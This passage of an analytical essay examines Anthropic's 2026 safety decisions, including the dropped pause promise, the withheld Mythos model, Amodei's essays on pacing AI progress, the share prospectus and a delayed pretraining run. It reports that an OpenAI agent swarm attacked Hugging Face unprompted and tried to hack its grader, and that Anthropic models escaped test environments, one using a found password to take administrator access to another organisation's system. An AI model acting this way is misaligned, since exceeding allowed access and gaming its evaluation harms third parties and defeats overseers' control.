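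In the policy, Anthropic attributed the change to a collective action problem, much like the prisoner's dilemma that Amodei used to explain the 2022 decision. Karnofsky, however, wrote that he does not see the race as a coordination problem, because some companies close behind the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. But players in a prisoner's dilemma also exploit a rival who holds back. Cooperation becomes hopeless only if the other companies would refuse to slow down even when everyone else agreed to, and Karnofsky's observation does not establish that.

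The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* argued that the change was part of a pattern in which Anthropic and its rivals were steadily weakening their commitments as profit incentives grew. It said that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind still had a robust commitment against releasing models it judged highly dangerous. TechTrenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* (2026) noted that Anthropic was valued at about $4 billion when it made the promise and $380 billion when it dropped it, twelve days after closing a $30 billion funding round. The writer accepted Kaplan's logic and did not claim that money caused the change, but was troubled that the industry's safest commitment was dropped once it became a disadvantage.

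The dates are weak evidence of motive, since almost anything a fast-growing company does will coincide with a record valuation. Karnofsky says he had been pushing for the change for about a year. Still, after raising $30 billion, Anthropic would find a long pause much harder than it would have in 2023, whatever its leaders intend.

Karnofsky also answered the objection that Anthropic was starting a race to the bottom by abandoning its promise first. He did not believe a voluntary policy would make any frontier company pause for long, so he thought little was lost by admitting it. If he is right, the race to the top had spread voluntary policies since 2023 without making companies willing to stop. He expects risk reports and roadmaps to work better, because outsiders can compare them across companies and embarrass the companies that do worse.

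The 2026 change ended Anthropic's promise to pause over danger, which was separate from its alleged commitment not to advance the frontier. Version 3.0 also introduced a rule that depends on who is ahead. Anthropic will delay development if it has a highly capable model, clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and no strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic defines "highly capable" as, roughly, able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year.

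| | Alleged frontier commitment | Promise to pause | Rule for when Anthropic leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date and form | About 2022, in private conversations | September 2023, in the RSP | February 2026, in an appendix to the RSP |
| When Anthropic holds back | When a launch would put it ahead, or meaningfully ahead | When its safeguards are too weak for the model | When it leads and cannot show that the risk is contained |
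| Effect of competitors catching up | Anthropic may release | None, outside an extreme emergency | Anthropic may proceed |
| What became of it | Never publicly confirmed or withdrawn | Dropped in February 2026 | In force from February 2026 |

The new rule and the alleged frontier commitment both allow Anthropic to proceed once others have caught up. But the new rule applies only after Anthropic has taken the lead, which people who believed in the frontier commitment expected it to avoid doing.

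That may not happen often, since leads now tend to last only weeks and Anthropic must judge its lead against unreleased models it cannot see. The company acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know whether the rule applies. It also promises that when it has strong evidence that every competitor with comparable models has contained the risk, it will match their safety measures, delaying if necessary. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

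Karnofsky, giving his own views, acknowledged that people had easily got the impression that the old RSP bound Anthropic to pause unilaterally, and wrote that "Anthropic is responsible for that". Critics had asked for a similar admission about the frontier commitment, without success.

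## Restraint at the frontier in 2026: Mythos, the call to slow down and the share listing

In February 2026, the same month it dropped its promise to pause even if its rivals did not, Anthropic had the first of a new class of models called Mythos. It announced that it was holding them back, and did not make them generally available until June. Anthropic believed it was months ahead of its rivals at the time. The chatbot it held back in 2022 was probably about as good as those its rivals had in-house, and it had said nothing publicly about that decision.

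### Mythos, February to June

The public first heard of Mythos on 26 March, when Fortune reported that Anthropic had accidentally left details of the unreleased model in a public database. Anthropic confirmed that the model existed and said it posed significant cybersecurity risks. On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, said it had no plan to release the model to the public, and opened it to selected organisations under Project Glasswing. Members, including Microsoft, Apple and the Linux Foundation, could use Mythos to find and fix security flaws in important software. About 50 organisations had access at first, and about 200 by early June.

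Outside tests gave Anthropic's concern some support. The UK AI Security Institute tried Mythos on a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks, and ranked it above Claude Opus 4.6 and two OpenAI models. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, found and patched 271 vulnerabilities with its help. But Anthropic's own figures gave reason for doubt. In a test based on Firefox, Mythos ran code of its choosing in 72.4% of attempts, but almost every success relied on the same two bugs, and without them the rate fell below 5%. Another tester found that all eight open-source models it tried could spot one of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. Mythos may therefore have been less exceptional than the announcement suggested, which would weaken the case for withholding it and shrink the lead Anthropic gave up.

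On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the same model as the restricted Mythos 5 but with more safeguards. Programs called classifiers screen requests, and a weaker Claude answers those concerning cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model. Three days later the US government barred foreigners from using either model, and Anthropic withdrew both from all customers, then restored general access on 1 July. The interruption was the government's decision, so it does not count as restraint by Anthropic.

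Amodei later described the delay in a post on X. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's estimate that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

| | Claude, 2022 | Mythos, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reason given | Misuse, unfinished safety testing and fear of a race | Misuse, above all for cyberattacks |
| Secrecy | No announcement until March 2023 | Leak in March, announcement on 7 April |
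| Who had access | Staff and a small circle of testers | About 50 organisations, later about 200 |
| Length | Roughly three to eight months before ChatGPT, then three and a half more before the first commercial launch | About four months, two of them after the announcement |
| What rivals knew | Rumours | The model's name and its claimed abilities |
| What ended it | A rival's release, then further testing | Stronger cyber safeguards |
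| Stated cost | The lead in consumer AI | Much of a lead of several months |

The danger from Mythos was specific, so Anthropic could say what would end the delay, and it could block the riskiest uses while selling access for the rest. In 2022, someone who feared that releasing Claude would set off a race could do neither.

Announcing the delay let outsiders examine Anthropic's claims, but it also showed rivals what to aim for. After European banks failed to get access to Mythos, the French company Mistral AI began developing its own model. By August the Financial Times was reporting that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, wanted a model of nearly the same size. Both companies would probably have built stronger models anyway, but there is little sign that withholding Mythos slowed anyone down. It may have reduced misuse, although a few members of a private Discord channel reportedly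 gained access on the day of the announcement.

Amodei's phrase about the lead also bears on the alleged frontier commitment. If Anthropic gave up only a chunk of its lead, it was still ahead when it released Fable 5, whereas in 2022, by his account, it had waited for another company to go first. Epoch's index put Claude 3 Opus, whose launch caused the original dispute, two to five weeks ahead of GPT-4. Even a remaining lead of six weeks would be longer, so Fable 5 has a better claim to have "meaningfully" advanced the public frontier. However, the lead is Amodei's own estimate, and he has reason to remember it as large because he was defending the decision to sacrifice part of it.

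### "We Must Pace the Frontier" and the launch that followed

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Two developments had persuaded him. One was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. He thought this had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The other was an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and other targets without being asked to, and tried to hack the system grading them. He worried that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

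Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would first give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with government help where competition law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Amodei also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", so Anthropic could keep building and releasing models without contradicting him.

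Amodei's view of the 2023 calls to slow AI fits awkwardly with his defence of the 2022 decision. He argued that those calls had made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. The models of the day could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them to solve the alignment problem was like learning human psychology from bacteria. If so, the "few months" he thinks the world gained because Anthropic held Claude back were less useful for alignment research than his other remarks imply. He could reply that the extra time had other uses, such as testing for misuse, or that the delay left more time now. The second reply works only if the delay also slowed the development of stronger models, and there is little evidence that it did.

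Rivals responded quickly. Altman agreed with the aim and said OpenAI would adopt the evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that "Dario is right" and added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

Musk's suggestion is close to what Gwern understood Anthropic's policy to be in 2022, but recursive self-improvement makes it much less useful. A withheld chatbot could do little to help its developer build the next one, whereas a model that writes code and runs experiments can speed up the laboratory's research even if it is never released. The laboratory's own capabilities can then advance faster while the public frontier stays where it is.

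Days after the essay, Reuters reported that Anthropic was weighing a new launch to counter GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's latest flagship. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical article in Tech Trenches, pointed out that this was ten days after Amodei had called for a slower pace. About a month later the blogger thezvi, a close follower and frequent critic of Anthropic, judged Opus 5.5 clearly the best model available, at least for the moment. He thought the company had struggled over the summer, when users disliked several of its models and were impressed by Astra.

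Amodei had spent years describing this commercial pressure. Anthropic had probably finished most of the work on Opus 5.5 before he published the essay, and delaying the model unilaterally might only have sent customers to OpenAI. But he had asked for more prudence now, and the launch, the first test of that request, came within two weeks. The essay did not rule out the launch, just as Core Views had not ruled out Claude 3 Opus. Still, people who had heard a call to slow down again had reason to feel that the company meant something narrower.

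Anthropic was asking the industry to slow down while preparing to raise money from investors for its own growth. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that the company had already filed a confidential draft of the documents it needed to sell shares to the public.

### Calvin's criticism and the nine decisions

In October, Anthropic's AI safety bill leaked and drew a backlash, and the company published a response. Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, wrote on 19 October that the response was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue. Amodei replied two days later in the post that gave his account of Mythos. He thanked Calvin, called his comments constructive and honest, and conceded that Anthropic could have handled some of his points better.

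Amodei spent most of the post defending the race to the top. He listed nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially and made AI safer. One was withholding Mythos. Another was making the biology safeguards so strict that, he said, biologists joke about them and rivals sometimes use them as a selling point against Claude. He said those safeguards had blocked possible attempts to use the models for biological weapons. He also cited Anthropic's role in SB 53, a California law on AI safety, and its refusal to serve firms controlled from China.

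The four decisions hurt Anthropic's business to different degrees. Turning away a customer loses a sale, and strict safeguards annoy customers who have honest reasons to ask about pathogens. Supporting a law that also binds rivals does much less harm, and a large company may even gain from rules that smaller ones struggle to meet. The Mythos delay probably hurt the most, if the lead was as long as Amodei believed.

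A list like this can show that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices for safety, but not how often, because a fair count would also include the times it put other goals ahead of safety. Samin had compiled some of those a year earlier, and Lovely had documented others. After reviewing Amodei's later claims about the company's record, thezvi concluded that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its short-term interests and sometimes does not.

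Amodei also told Calvin that the race to the top "only works" from the frontier, in Constantin's paraphrase. Almost six weeks later, Amodei (2026) put it less strongly in a footnote to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Correcting what he called a common assumption, he wrote that a company can still pull others upwards without leading, though less powerfully.

In the same essay he acknowledged "a real tension": leading gives a company more influence, but "being ahead also accelerates the field". He said Anthropic had tried to balance the two for six years and had surely made mistakes. The critics of Claude 3 Opus had been asking Anthropic since March 2024 to admit that being ahead speeds up the field. He now admitted it and argued that the influence was worth it. He did not mention any earlier understanding that Anthropic would stay behind, or say when it had stopped applying.

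He supported the claim about influence with an example from recruitment. Many candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he wrote, and he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This mechanism is plausible, and it does not require Anthropic to have the best model. But thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, pointed out that candidates who want to fit in may cite a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which gives other companies a false idea of what matters to recruits. His larger objection was that Anthropic's own standard is far too low, so pulling rivals up to it does little to make up for drawing them into a race.

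### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed its share prospectus on 26 October. On the cover of the *Form S-1* (2026), it told investors that as a public benefit corporation it must balance their financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. This duty allows the company to delay a model at its shareholders' expense but doesn't oblige it to.

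The section on risks is more revealing, because a company can face legal penalties for misleading investors in a prospectus, a risk that Amodei's earlier assurances in podcasts and over dinner did not carry. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, a syndicated report, says that Anthropic had delayed pretraining a new frontier model to improve its protection against theft. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model, when it learns from huge amounts of text. Anthropic warned that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it trailing competitors. Tech Trenches also quotes its warning that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

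Anthropic also disclosed in the filing that four of its models had got out of their test environments and into real computer systems, in sessions lasting between 10 and 34 hours. An error had left the tests connected to the internet. While working on an impossible task, one early model found a stored password and used it to gain administrator access to another organisation's system. Anthropic then suspended some security tests and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning exercises. These pauses also involved some sacrifice, but they responded to particular failures and did not hold back a finished product.

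The prospectus is less restrained about racing than Amodei's essays. According to thezvi's close reading, Anthropic told investors that it would not pace the frontier alone. It would admit the evaluators, but the other measures had to apply across the industry. He read the core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and reported that Anthropic expected to lose to its rivals if it failed to do this. He also thought the company was playing down both the dangers and its willingness to pay for safety. A prospectus has to list threats to the business, so some of this was bound to sound colder than an essay. Still, Anthropic told investors that falling behind in AI that builds AI threatened its survival, six weeks after Amodei had named the same process as a main reason to slow down.

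The reports on what the prospectus says about restraint concern 2026, and the evidence for the founders' view of 2022 is thinner. In the standfirst of his November article, Singh wrote that the founders had told investors there was one decision they were prepared to make again. The standfirst neither names the decision nor quotes the founders, though readers will naturally assume it means keeping Claude private, because he had just told that story. Amodei's hedged verdict to Perrigo is better evidence.

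Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, asked who at the company could insist on a delay once it had investors to satisfy. Anthropic's specialists examine each model for dangerous abilities before release, and the company then decides case by case whether to delay, restrict or withhold it. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate. If they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models already create the same danger, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve.

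The trust elects a majority of the board, but the seven founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the ordinary votes. According to thezvi, founders and employees together can overrule the trust. So the people who decided to hold Claude back in 2022 still largely control whether to withhold or release a model.

Sharma also suggested that any board should ask its finance chief to model a 90-day delay, to see whether using the safeguard would cause a financial crisis. On the figures that thezvi collected, Anthropic would pass that test. It had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and owed around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years. Spread evenly, that is $45 billion to $64 billion a year, or $11 billion to $16 billion for 90 days, and the chips could do other work in the meantime. The main risks of a delay would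 be losing customers and falling behind competitors, which are much harder to estimate.

Anthropic priced its shares at $83, and they began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. The sale raised $81 billion, the most of any public offering on record, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* put the company's value at $2 trillion during the first day and about $1.3 trillion soon afterwards.

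### The delay announced on 30 November

Eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced in his second essay on pacing that Anthropic would start pretraining its next model at least six weeks late, in January instead of November. Fortune's headline, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), was inaccurate because the model did not yet exist. Anthropic has separately paused the general release of some existing models, and the essay also announced a restriction on how its researchers use new models.

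| What Anthropic is holding back | Terms |
|---|---|
| Pretraining of the next generation | Moves from November to January, and later still if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress by then |
| General release of new frontier models | On hold until the classifiers that catch misuse improve |
| Using a new frontier model to improve future ones | Not for 14 days after training; Anthropic may lengthen this. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt |
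| Models already on sale | No change |

Anthropic wants to use the six weeks to better protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that someone would need to steal to copy it) and to improve alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company was moving more than 100 people to safety work, including several of its most senior capabilities leads. They came from teams working on pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models), according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Moving them is a more convincing sign of restraint than the January date, because they cannot work full-time on capabilities while doing safety work.

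Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic deserves credit for fixing them, but having so many may help explain why it might want more time before training a model that others might want to steal.

Amodei called six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. At the recent rate of progress, Epoch's index rises about 1.7 points in six weeks, which is more than Claude 3 Opus's lead over GPT-4. The real loss could be smaller, because Anthropic might make up for the late start before release, and stronger security might have delayed the training run anyway.

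The 14-day rule deals more directly with recursive self-improvement. Amodei also asked Congress for a law that would make every frontier laboratory wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, 84 days after Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 69 days after that. If it finishes training new models at about the same rate, a 14-day wait would cover a sixth to a fifth of the interval between them, a 60-day wait most of it, and a 90-day wait all of it. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a limit it can probably manage, and it wants the longer wait only if every frontier laboratory has to follow it. That is consistent with the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

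The Tech Trenches article doubted that the delay meant much, because nobody outside Anthropic had seen the November date or would see training begin in January, and the company alone would decide when it was satisfied. Anthropic had already told investors in October that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining "for more than a month", apparently the same delay. At that point it described the delay as a business risk, and after the listing as leadership on safety. The article did accept that Anthropic had moved something, since inventing a delay in a prospectus would be dangerous. The embedded evaluators could also confirm the dates if Anthropic let them publish what they saw, though thezvi complained that they were not getting all the access that Amodei had promised in September, partly because companies want to protect their trade secrets.

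Anthropic kept releasing products, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before the listing. The hold on new general releases described in the essay must apply to later models or to versions the public has not heard of. Outsiders cannot tell how many launches it has postponed, though Scripps News quotes Amodei as writing of "costly delays".

Investors did not seem to mind the delay. The shares rose about 7% that morning, or roughly $90 billion on a company worth $1.3 trillion. The Tech Trenches piece warned against reading much into this, because MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes the same day, which forces some funds to buy it. But if the market does reward caution, the delay is weaker evidence of Anthropic's motives than its unannounced wait in 2022, since a company that cared only about its share price might have made the same announcement.

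Nolan reported that Anthropic was facing mounting criticism from the AI safety community, which it had once considered its closest ally. Some of that criticism concerned Amodei's continued refusal to support a complete pause in AI development. He repeated that such a pause was neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first, and said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. In his reply, thezvi asked how the company would ever find that out, and whether Amodei would consider an indefinite pause desirable if every relevant country and company joined it.

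Rivals' quick agreement in September did not extend to training dates. Altman had promised to match Anthropic on evaluators, a step that gives up some secrecy but barely slows a company down, and Scripps News reported no rival matching the delay. The day before Amodei published his essay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for the latest leap in its Gemini models.
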